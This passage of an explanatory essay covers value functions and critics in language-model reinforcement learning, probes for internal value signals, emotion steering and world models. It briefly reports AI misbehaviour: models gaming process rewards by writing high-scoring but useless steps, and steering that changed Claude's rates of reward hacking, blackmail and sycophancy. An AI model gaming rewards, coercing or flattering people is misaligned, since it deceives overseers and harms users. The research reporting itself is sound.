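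A critic is usually about as large as the model it evaluates, so it roughly doubles the memory needed for training. It also has to process and learn from every token the model generates. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this raises the computation for each round of training by 80%.

Long chains of thought made the estimates worse. With λ = 0.95, the final reward's weight in the advantage of a token written 1,000 tokens earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²². The training signal for early tokens then comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates, which are poor at the start of training. The trouble that DeepSeek reported, as Patel paraphrased it, came from how widely partial attempts vary. A model writing code may start with the wrong idea and later change it, so a visible error doesn't necessarily mean that the attempt will fail. This makes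 value harder to learn but still meaningful, since an error that the model usually catches should lower the estimate less than one it usually misses.

### What the critic adds

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.43. GRPO gives every token of the correct answer an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and every token of the wrong answers −0.25/0.43 = −0.58.

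Suppose one failed answer began well. A critic estimates its chance of success at 0.25 before the first step, 0.6 after it, 0.1 after the second step and 0 at the end.

| Step | Critic's estimate | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good start | 0.25 → 0.6 | +0.35 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2. Mistake | 0.6 → 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
| 3. Wrong answer | 0.1 → 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.58 |

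With λ = 0, the errors show where the mistake happened and reward the good start. With λ = 1, the mistake still gets the largest penalty, but the good start is penalized too because this attempt ended badly.

GRPO can find the good first step without a critic, but it needs many answers for the luck of individual attempts to average out, and the table shows only one. If the critic is right, 60% of answers that begin with this step will succeed. If the group average also stays at 0.25 and the division by the standard deviation is left out, as in some versions of GRPO, the step gets +0.75 in 60% of cases and −0.25 in the other 40%, which averages +0.35. With the critic, the step got the same credit from a single answer.

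GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. A critic that has learned from other problems to recognize progress could still distinguish the more promising failed answers from the rest.

### Why critics are hard to train

Shan and colleagues tested critics separately from the rest of reinforcement learning. They froze one language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict that model's chance of solving a maths problem from a partial answer. To estimate the true chances, they had the frozen model complete each of 14,190 partial answers 16 times and counted how often it succeeded. They trained each size of critic ten times, using different random seeds.

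An ordinary critic reads the partial answer once and outputs a number. These critics had similar errors at every size, which is unusual because making a language model larger normally improves it. The errors also varied sharply from seed to seed.

The team's explanation comes from complexity theory. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it outputs a number. Theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, this confines it to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. Han Zhong, who also worked on the critic study, and Guhao Feng constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as anything in P. If P is larger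 than TC⁰, as most theorists believe, no transformer can compute those values in a single pass, however many parameters it has. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because each new token allows another pass.

This argument is suggestive but far from conclusive for mathematics homework, because it concerns the exact values of the best possible policy in problems built to be hard. A critic needs only an approximate value for one particular model, and nobody has shown that this is equally difficult. Other researchers blame the training method. *Start Classifying* (2026), for instance, keeps the single pass but proposes training critics by classification instead of the usual method, which fits one number by squared error.

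Still, the remedy that follows from the theory worked. Shan's team built critics that reason in writing, for about 300 tokens on average, before giving a score from 0 to 10. These had lower errors than ordinary critics at every size, improved as they grew, and varied less between seeds. When choosing among eight possible next steps, the reasoning critic picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

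The critic's prompt also included the size of the model being judged and how often that model had been succeeding, because value depends on the policy. GPT-5 estimated the model's chances of success poorly, despite being far better at mathematics. Its mean squared error was 0.164 without the size and success rate and 0.129 with them, or typical errors of about 0.40 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained for the task had a mean squared error of 0.051. GPT-5 may well have known whether each step was correct, but asking a strong model to review the work isn't enough to get a good value function, because estimating value also requires knowing whether the particular model being judged will recover from a wrong step.

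Better estimates led to somewhat better training. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with GRPO, with an improved form of PPO called VC-PPO, and with the reasoning critic, a method they call GenAC. VC-PPO pretrains an ordinary critic and avoids the shrinking weights described above. These are the percentages of correct answers on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GRPO (mean of 3 runs) | VC-PPO (mean of 3 runs) | GenAC (1 run) |
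|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 74.5 |
| MATH-500 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Minerva Math | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.3 |
| Average | 50.0 | 50.8 | 51.9 |

GenAC's lead over VC-PPO comes almost entirely from the first two rows. Those tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so the gain is roughly one extra problem on each. GenAC also used about 4.5 times as much total computation as GRPO, which got no extra training to compensate. The team points out that GenAC was still pulling ahead when training stopped after 200 steps, and that the critic could be made to use less computation. There is good evidence that reasoning improves value estimates, but so far only weak evidence that this makes a model much better at mathematics.

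### Substitutes for a critic

Developers who want to assign credit more finely than GRPO does can use a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer, while an ordinary reward model scores the whole answer. Some process reward models learn from people who mark individual steps as right or wrong, which is expensive. Others learn from labels produced by a language model, which continues from each step several times. The step's label is the fraction of these attempts that succeed. This fraction is effectively a value estimate for the model that made the attempts, so it goes out of date as training changes the policy.

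Developers also use the two kinds of score differently. They use a critic's estimate as a baseline for the real reward, so with λ = 1 a bad critic slows learning but doesn't change what the model is learning to do. They usually add a process reward to the real reward, so the model can earn reward by writing steps that score well but don't help solve the problem, which is a form of reward hacking.

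Another option is to make the extra attempts during training instead of learning an estimate. VinePPO, a method from 2025, does this from points partway through each answer. The resulting estimates are unbiased but require much more computation. Under Shan and colleagues' assumptions, judging one answer of 2,048 tokens at 17 points, with four continuations from each, takes about 70,000 additional tokens. They estimate that each round takes 4.3 times as much total computation as PPO.

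VinePPO and GRPO estimate value and then discard the estimate, so they have only what Fox and Loewenstein call a volatile representation of value, not a value function.

### Long tasks and the return of the critic

Credit assignment gets harder when a model works as an agent, using tools and reacting to the results. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites one set-up in which agents fixing software took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an agent makes one bad tool call on turn 3 and fails, GRPO penalises the sensible turns after it as much as the bad one. Zhang counted 56 new methods for assigning credit in language-model training between January 2024 and July 2026, and more than half dealt at least partly with agents.

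Many of these methods replace the critic with information from the language model itself. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the model a successful outcome and measure how probable each earlier action is given that outcome. Actions that fit the outcome well get more credit. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, their 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 77.6% for GRPO.

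*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines GRPO's credit for whole attempts with a comparison of the steps that different attempts took from the same observation. The comparison gets more weight at steps where the model had given its own response a low probability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method had a 96.9% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture of the two kinds of credit. Shuffling the weights among the steps cut success to 88.5%, which is good evidence that it matters which steps get the extra weight.

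Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, come closest to rebuilding a value function. During training, they compare the probability of each action with and without a hint about useful skills. If the hint makes an action more likely, they count that as evidence that the attempt will succeed. They add up this evidence turn by turn to get a running estimate of success, and give most credit to the turns that changed it most. The change in the estimate plays the same part as a prediction error, although they call the method critic-free and do not treat the estimate as a true probability. AgentOPSD reached 89.1% on ALFWorld, against 81.2% for GRPO. Tan's study reports a different GRPO score for a model of the same size, so comparing results across these papers is risky. Such methods work only if the model already has some information about which actions lead to success.

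Other researchers have returned to real critics, partly because agents' attempts vary greatly in length and GRPO can't learn from a group until its slowest attempt finishes. By then the model may have changed, which makes the older attempts less useful. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, have the model make just one attempt at each task and train it on that attempt as soon as it ends. With no group to average, they use a critic to supply the expectation.

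The critic needed several adjustments to work: pretraining it on a lot of data, updating it twice for every update of the model, and freezing its attention layers, where most of the instability arose. Text from tools was also skipped, so that the critic didn't have to predict the value of words the model hadn't written.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.8% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after training with a critic and a single attempt at each problem. Training with GRPO and the same stabilising technique gave scores of 93.5% and 27.0%. When the critic was replaced with an average of recent rewards for each problem, still with single attempts, the model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below its 80.4% before reinforcement learning. How well a learner predicts its rewards seems to matter a great deal when it gets only one attempt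 at each task.

The Chinese company Z.ai used this method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), earlier GLM models were trained with GRPO. The team switched to PPO with a critic because the new tasks were so long that it had to split attempts into pieces, which were awkward to average. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the same technique for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

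It is unclear how many other developers have done the same, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually describe their reinforcement learning in enough detail. Even Sutskever, who was at OpenAI until 2024, told Patel only that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was "ostensibly" trained without a value function.

### Speed or new ability?

Wei and colleagues ran what is probably the best test so far of Sutskever's claim that models can manage without a value function, "just more slowly". They compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the number of attempts the model makes before each update because this should affect the two methods differently.

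Attempts succeed and fail partly by luck, so any update points in a somewhat random direction. A critic reduces this noise, but its own mistakes can push every update slightly the wrong way. More attempts average out the noise and do nothing about the critic's mistakes. The team approximates how well an update lines up with the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect, as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of attempts, ν measures the noise, and c is the alignment that would remain with unlimited attempts. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000:

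| Attempts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The training runs mostly followed this pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 and 16 attempts per update, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and above. With a 4-billion-parameter agent working at a computer's command line, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. Hou's results came from training with 128 attempts per update, a size at which a critic would be expected to help.

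So Sutskever's view holds up fairly well, though he overestimated value functions in one respect. A model that relies heavily on a poor critic can perform worse than a model with no critic.

Learning without a critic can be much slower, though. In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum, when each attempt lasted 5 actions, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. It needed 256 attempts at 25 actions and 65,536 at 200 actions. With a simulated running robot, some versions of PPO were still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. If the number of attempts needed keeps growing like this, a task that takes a week may require too many to be practical without a critic, even if it could be learned in principle. Some situations also can't be repeated. A user who asks for help once provides only one outcome, so there is no group to compare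 it with.

The experiments were limited to small models, and each command-line result came from a single training run. The critics had access to reference answers or grading tests that were hidden from the model, and might do worse without them. The experiments also don't test Sutskever's idea of learning from a bad decision before the attempt is over. Even in Hou's system, training doesn't start until the attempt ends, and the critic only helps to divide up the credit afterwards.

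The command-line agent trained with a critic on 128 attempts per update did as well as the one trained with GRPO on 512, using about a quarter of the computation. This reduction is useful in practice, but it applies only to reinforcement learning. It doesn't reduce the trillions of tokens used earlier, in pre-training, which involves no critic.

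## Do large language models form value estimates without being trained to?

A language model trained without a critic could still develop value estimates, as Sutskever thought possible. Since he and Patel spoke, researchers have found more signals inside language models that predict success, including some that resemble prediction errors. There is good evidence that these signals exist and some evidence that they affect what models do. But a brain also uses prediction errors to change its synapses, the connections between neurons, whereas a deployed model's weights stay fixed.

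### What a policy reveals about value

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from a formula that links good choices to values:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, Q(s,a) is the value of that action, and V(s) is the value of the situation. The temperature τ sets how random the policy is. The formula makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), so the policy takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes worse ones.

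Suppose a model can take one of two next steps in a proof, with action values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the temperature is 0.25. The policy gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Anyone who knows the temperature can calculate from these probabilities that the action values differ by 0.5. But action values of 0.6 and 0.1 would produce the same probabilities. So even in this ideal case, the probabilities at one point show how much better one step is than another, but not how well the proof is going.

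The formula holds only for a policy that has already found the best balance between earning reward and keeping its choices varied. (V includes a bonus for variety, so it differs slightly from the value function defined earlier.) Language models don't meet this condition, because pre-training makes them match existing text. If most writers make a certain algebra mistake, the model should give that mistake a high probability. Xu's team offers the formula as a reason to look for value estimates, not as proof that they exist.

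Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, tested whether a real model's probabilities carry this information. They stopped Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, partway through its solutions to 500 maths problems, mostly at points where it was unusually unsure of the next token. For each possible next token with a probability of at least 1%, they had the model finish the solution 128 times and counted how often it succeeded. The probabilities were barely better than guessing at ranking the tokens by success rate, scoring 50.9% where guessing would score 50%.

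This test was hard because the best candidate at each point beat the worst by only 7.3 percentage points on average. With 128 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so luck probably explains much of these gaps. Still, if the model has a useful value estimate at such points, researchers will have to look for it in the model's internal activity.

### What a probe can show

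Researchers usually look for value estimates with a probe, a small predictor trained on a model's internal activity while the model is left unchanged. A probe that predicts success on new problems shows that the activity contains information about whether the model will succeed, but the model may not use that information. For instance, long questions tend to be harder, so a probe could predict failure from any activity that reflects a question's length, even if that activity had no effect on the answer.

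To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Showing that the signal drives learning requires further evidence that a surprisingly good or bad result changes how the model behaves afterwards.

### Predicting success from inside the model

Researchers were already studying this in 2022, when an Anthropic team trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. Others soon found that a model's activations reflect whether a statement is true. Xu's team wanted to know how few of those activations are enough to predict success.

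For each token, every layer of a transformer outputs a hidden state, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Xu's team calls each position a neuron, though "coordinate" is less misleading. They had a model solve problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They used TD learning to train a probe, a two-layer network, to estimate value from the hidden states of one of the model's layers. They chose TD learning because a probe fitted directly to the final reward might rely only on fixed features of the question.

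Next, they removed the inputs the probe weighted least and tested it before the model began its answer. The probe did about as well with 1% of the inputs as with all of them. In a 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 36 out of 3,584.

The predictions were only moderately good. Their average AUC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from question length alone scored 0.62, and for one of the four models they were better than the probe's on both benchmarks. Much of the early signal may therefore reflect how hard the question looks. Apparent difficulty is a legitimate part of value, but a value function should also track progress. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

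To look for signals of progress, the team split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the solution several times from each break. They defined each paragraph's prediction error as the change in the model's success rate from the break before it to the break after it. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors and called the coordinates it relied on "dopamine neurons", after the cells that behave similarly in animals. In their examples, one coordinate in layer 5 rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made a mistake.

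The overall result is weaker than these examples suggest. Averaged across the layers of one model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.28 when the team counted only paragraphs where the chance of success changed by more than 0.3. It fell to 0.15 when they included changes down to 0.1. Still, using the probe to choose among four possible continuations at each paragraph break gave three models an average score of 72.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 66.1% for random choice.

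Several of the models had already been through reinforcement learning, which could have created the signal. The team therefore trained a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B, a base model without reinforcement learning, and compared the results with those for two models that other developers had made from it using reinforcement learning. In each comparison, about 44% of the top coordinates were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance. This suggests that pre-training had already produced much of the signal, although the method might select the same coordinates in related models for some other reason.

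Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a stronger signal of mistakes in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden states at the first step of reasoning predicted errors with an AUC of 0.79, before any error had appeared in the text. A simple probe reached an AUC of 0.95, while the confidence the models expressed in words was uninformative.

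Yang's team found weaker information about individual tokens. Their best probe scored 58.7% at ranking the candidates, compared with 50.9% for the model's own probabilities. They picked this probe from hundreds of combinations of layer, type of activity and size, which probably inflated its score. But probes trained on shuffled data scored about 50%, so the signal seems to be real, though small.

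### What happens when researchers interfere

Xu's team then tested whether the model depends on the value coordinates. In Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores 75.2% on MATH500, they set the top 1% of value coordinates to zero in one layer at a time. For comparison, they did the same with random coordinates and with coordinates chosen using Wanda, a standard method for finding the important parts of a network.

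| Layer changed | Value coordinates zeroed | Random coordinates zeroed | Wanda's choice zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value coordinates in layer 2 barely changed factual recall. Accuracy went from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. However, the team compared recall with reasoning only in layer 2, where MATH500 accuracy fell least.

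A drop to 1.2% is more than one would expect from losing a value estimate, because a policy trained with a critic still works without it. A model that can't estimate its progress might continue with bad approaches for too long, but it should still solve the easy problems. Perhaps these coordinates help keep any long text coherent. Damage to coherence would also leave recall mostly intact, because a factual answer takes only a few tokens, while a maths solution can take hundreds.

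Xu's team calls the results preliminary and names two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different coordinates. The selected coordinates might also overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, which a network can depend on for reasons unrelated to reward. But when the team zeroed four other kinds of component known to be unusual or important, the largest drop in MATH500 score was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value coordinates in the same layer. The team also credits Nell Watson's independent, pre-registered replication with improving their understanding of the results.

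Yuan's team drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar collapse. They tried to repair faulty solutions by copying in hidden states from correct ones, but the text stopped making sense and accuracy fell to 0%. Their other interventions failed too, and they concluded that the error signal reflects what is going wrong but does not cause it. I don't put much weight on either conclusion, because breaking a network shows that something in the damaged part mattered but not what it did.

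Yang's team intervened more gently. At up to 64 uncertain points in each solution, they made the model continue with the token their probe rated highest. Accuracy on 100 new problems was 54.5%, compared with 50.2% for ordinary sampling (the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.6 to 8.3 percentage points). Choosing at random among the plausible tokens gave 51.8%, so the probe may account for only part of the gain. The researchers were using the information to choose tokens, and the model did worse in ordinary sampling even though it had the same information.

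### Emotions and a sense of how things are going

Sutskever's comparison of value functions to emotions raises the question of whether language models have anything like emotions that affects their choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude write short stories about characters who felt it. They then averaged the hidden states across those stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave a vector for each emotion, a pattern of activity that they could look for while Claude processed other text or add to the hidden states, which is called steering.

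The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active when a cheerful user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg. The team thinks such representations arise because they help predict human writing. An angry customer, for instance, writes differently from a satisfied one.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the team asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess. They then steered Claude with a vector while it processed half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would choose the steered one about 77%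 of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated strongly (0.85) with how well that vector had predicted Claude's preferences beforehand. Steering also changed how often Claude engaged in reward hacking, blackmail and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

So these representations can influence decisions, as an animal's sense of value does, but they aren't a value function in the sense used here. They represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including the user's or a fictional character's, and the team found no lasting emotional state belonging to Claude. Their effect on preferences also doesn't show that they estimate future reward.

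Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found a representation closer to a general measure of how well things are going. They trained several models by reinforcement learning in a maze whose symbols had no emotional associations, and extracted one vector for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. The two vectors were nearly opposite. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and repeatedly backtrack in their reasoning. The same happened in models that had never been trained in the maze, so reinforcement learning seems to have used an existing representation.

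Going back and giving up are what a low value estimate ought to cause, which makes this better evidence than a general collapse in accuracy. However, steering shows what a signal can do when researchers amplify it, and it may do much less in normal use. (Neither team claims that the models feel anything.)

### Learning from surprises within a prompt

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for prediction errors in Meta's Llama 3 70B while it learned a game from the results listed in its prompt. Learning from a prompt in this way, which doesn't change the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

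The game was a simplified version of the two-step task. The first choice, left or right, led to one of two situations but brought no reward, and a second choice then brought a reward. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and choices in the first seven were random so that Llama would explore. Llama often found the best route, but a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. Q-learning, which learns from TD errors, predicted Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards.

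The team trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each of Llama's hidden states as a combination of a few features from a long list. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors of the Q-learning model. It jumped when the rewards or the layout of the game changed unexpectedly. When the team switched this feature off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least related to prediction errors did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. When the team instead made the prediction-error feature strongly negative, the value signals in later layers weakened, as one would expect if Llama used the errors to update its value estimates.

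In a second test, Llama predicted the moves of a separate Q-learning program navigating a grid. Some features correlated with that program's prediction errors at 0.75 or higher, and switching off four of them made Llama's predictions worse. This fits the idea that value estimates could arise from next-token prediction, because such estimates help predict what someone with a goal will do next.

In a third test, which had no rewards, Llama predicted each next step of a random walk through a network of connected places. One feature correlated at 0.60 with the TD errors of a program that learns which places tend to come up later. Switching that feature off cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The signal may therefore be a general one for learning to predict, a role that some neuroscientists also propose for dopamine.

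This is the best evidence so far that a language model uses prediction errors, because removing one feature had the specific effects that the theory predicts. Caution is still needed because the team picked the best match from a very large set of features, used autoencoders trained only on these tasks, and studied only one model in detail. They also didn't compare Llama's choices in the game with those of a planner, which would have done well too because every choice had a fixed result.

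### Learning that lasts

Llama retained what it learned in the game only while the game was in its prompt. Lasting learning would require a process that uses the value estimates to change the weights.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method in which the model writes two answers to each prompt. A linear probe uses the model's hidden states and uncertainty for one answer to predict the average reward for that prompt. The training algorithm then uses this prediction as the expected reward for the other answer, because an expectation based on the answer being judged would bias the training.

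The probe predicted rewards about as well as a separate critic the size of the model, and often better. With the same amount of computation, the method outperformed DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, in training on six kinds of problem, including maths, code and logic. This shows that a model's internal value information is good enough to guide its own training. However, the probe gives one expected reward for the whole answer, so every token gets the same credit, as in GRPO. It doesn't evaluate partial answers, a harder task that Shan and colleagues found ordinary critics do poorly.

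The learning also depends on an algorithm that developers run from outside the model and normally stop when they deploy it. An unexpectedly bad result can change a person's brain, so that they still remember the lesson the next day. A deployed language model may also detect that a result was worse than expected and adjust for the rest of the conversation, but it starts the next conversation with the same weights.

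## Do large language models build world models and plan with them?

An agent can use a value estimate to judge how well things are going, but to plan, it also has to predict what each of its options would lead to. Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, two of the most prominent critics of language models, argue for different reasons that the models can't do this properly. Both have a commercial interest in the answer. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn from their own experience, and LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop a different kind of world model.

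### Sutton's argument

Sutton invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, including TD learning. He put his case to Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), and it comes down to four premises:

1. A world model lets a system predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions.
2. Next-token prediction trains a language model to predict what a person would say.
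3. People have world models, but imitating what they say is not the same as having one.
4. A system that really predicts something will be surprised if it turns out otherwise, and will change as a result. A language model in use does not change.

Patel objected that a model will predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton replied that the model is only answering a question and nothing in it will adjust if the user says something else.

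The second premise describes only part of the training text. People also write down chess games, laboratory results, and computer commands followed by whatever the computer printed. To predict the printed output, a model has to predict what the computer will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sets this out formally. If a text alternates between observations and actions (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on), next-token prediction trains the model to estimate two kinds of probability:

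p(aₜ | everything so far)

p(oₜ₊₁ | everything so far, and aₜ)

The first is a policy, learned from whoever was acting. The second is a world model, because it predicts the probable results of an action. The same network can learn both with the same loss function. So the training method allows a network to learn a world model, although it might also learn another way to predict the text.

The fourth premise is about learning, which is separate from planning. People can plan routes with a printed map even though it doesn't change when a road closes. Language models also seem to adjust to surprises within a prompt, as Llama did in the game that Demircan's team studied.

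### LeCun's argument

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, objects to what language models predict as well as to how they act. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act well, a system must predict the results of possible actions and search for actions that achieve its goal.
2. Video, sound and sensor readings are continuous and noisy, and many of their details are unpredictable.
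3. A generative model, which predicts the data itself, has to deal with all of those details.
4. A better system would convert its observations into an abstract representation that leaves the unpredictable details out, and then predict how that representation will change.
5. Language models are generative, and agents built from them go straight from a situation to an action without imagining the effect.

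A driver, for instance, needs to predict whether the car in front will brake, but not how the leaves on the trees will move. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns the abstract representation and the predictor together. The main difficulty is that the representation can collapse, meaning that the network represents every scene in the same way. Its predictions are then perfect but useless, so training must also make the representation carry information.

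The third premise is most convincing for networks that output a single best guess. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. The guess with the smallest average squared error is in the middle, where the ball never goes, and in predicted video this averaging causes blur. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each. LeCun writes that generative prediction "works great for text", so his argument applies mainly to robots and video.

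A milder version of the problem occurs in text. If a model predicts "the drawer is now open" and the record reads "you open the drawer", next-token prediction penalizes it for the wording even though it got the result right. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) avoids this by having the model predict what will follow an action and rewarding it when the prediction is close in meaning to what followed. This training made agents significantly better at ALFWorld's household tasks and at τ² Bench, a customer-service test, even though it never rewarded them for completing a task. The result supports LeCun's first premise, since agents acted better after learning to predict consequences, and it shows that a language model can learn to make such predictions.

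Yann LeCun said in a lecture at Brown that "almost none" of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Researchers have tested this claim, which concerns the fifth premise, by examining both the internal workings of networks and their behavior.

### Othello boards and Manhattan streets

The best-known evidence for a world model inside a sequence predictor comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on transcripts that listed only the squares played, without giving it the board or the rules. More than 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. Memory alone doesn't explain this, because when the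 team excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the network still predicted legal moves in games that began with it.

The researchers then trained probes to read the board from the network's activity. The probes got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activity until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then checked which moves the network predicted were legal. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions had about 0.1 errors per board, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is stronger evidence than most of the interventions on value signals described earlier, because the change in behaviour was specific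 and the researchers could predict it.

But a network's model of the world can be incoherent even when a probe can read the current state from its activity. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns that the networks suggested were legal, and a probe could usually read the current junction from their activity. The street map that the team reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over the top of others.

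Because of these errors, the network trained on shortest routes handled detours badly. When the researchers forced it to take a detour at about 1% of turns, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys did much better, probably because its training data included far more of the unusual positions a detour can lead to. The quality of a network's world model seems to depend heavily on how varied its training data is.

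Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test on Othello. If a network represents games as boards, it should also use boards when it learns a new task, and so give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The team gave each board a random label, trained the network on 100 examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

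The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Predicting legal moves never required it to tell such boards apart. Training on Othello moves still helped with other tasks that depend on the board. When the networks learned to judge which player had more discs, the trained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the one without that training reached 75.4%. The trained network had learned a good deal about the board, but mostly what was useful for predicting the next move.

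### Kepler or Newton?

The main experiment in the 2025 study was about planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also predicts things that Kepler's ellipses can't, such as what would happen if another star passed nearby.

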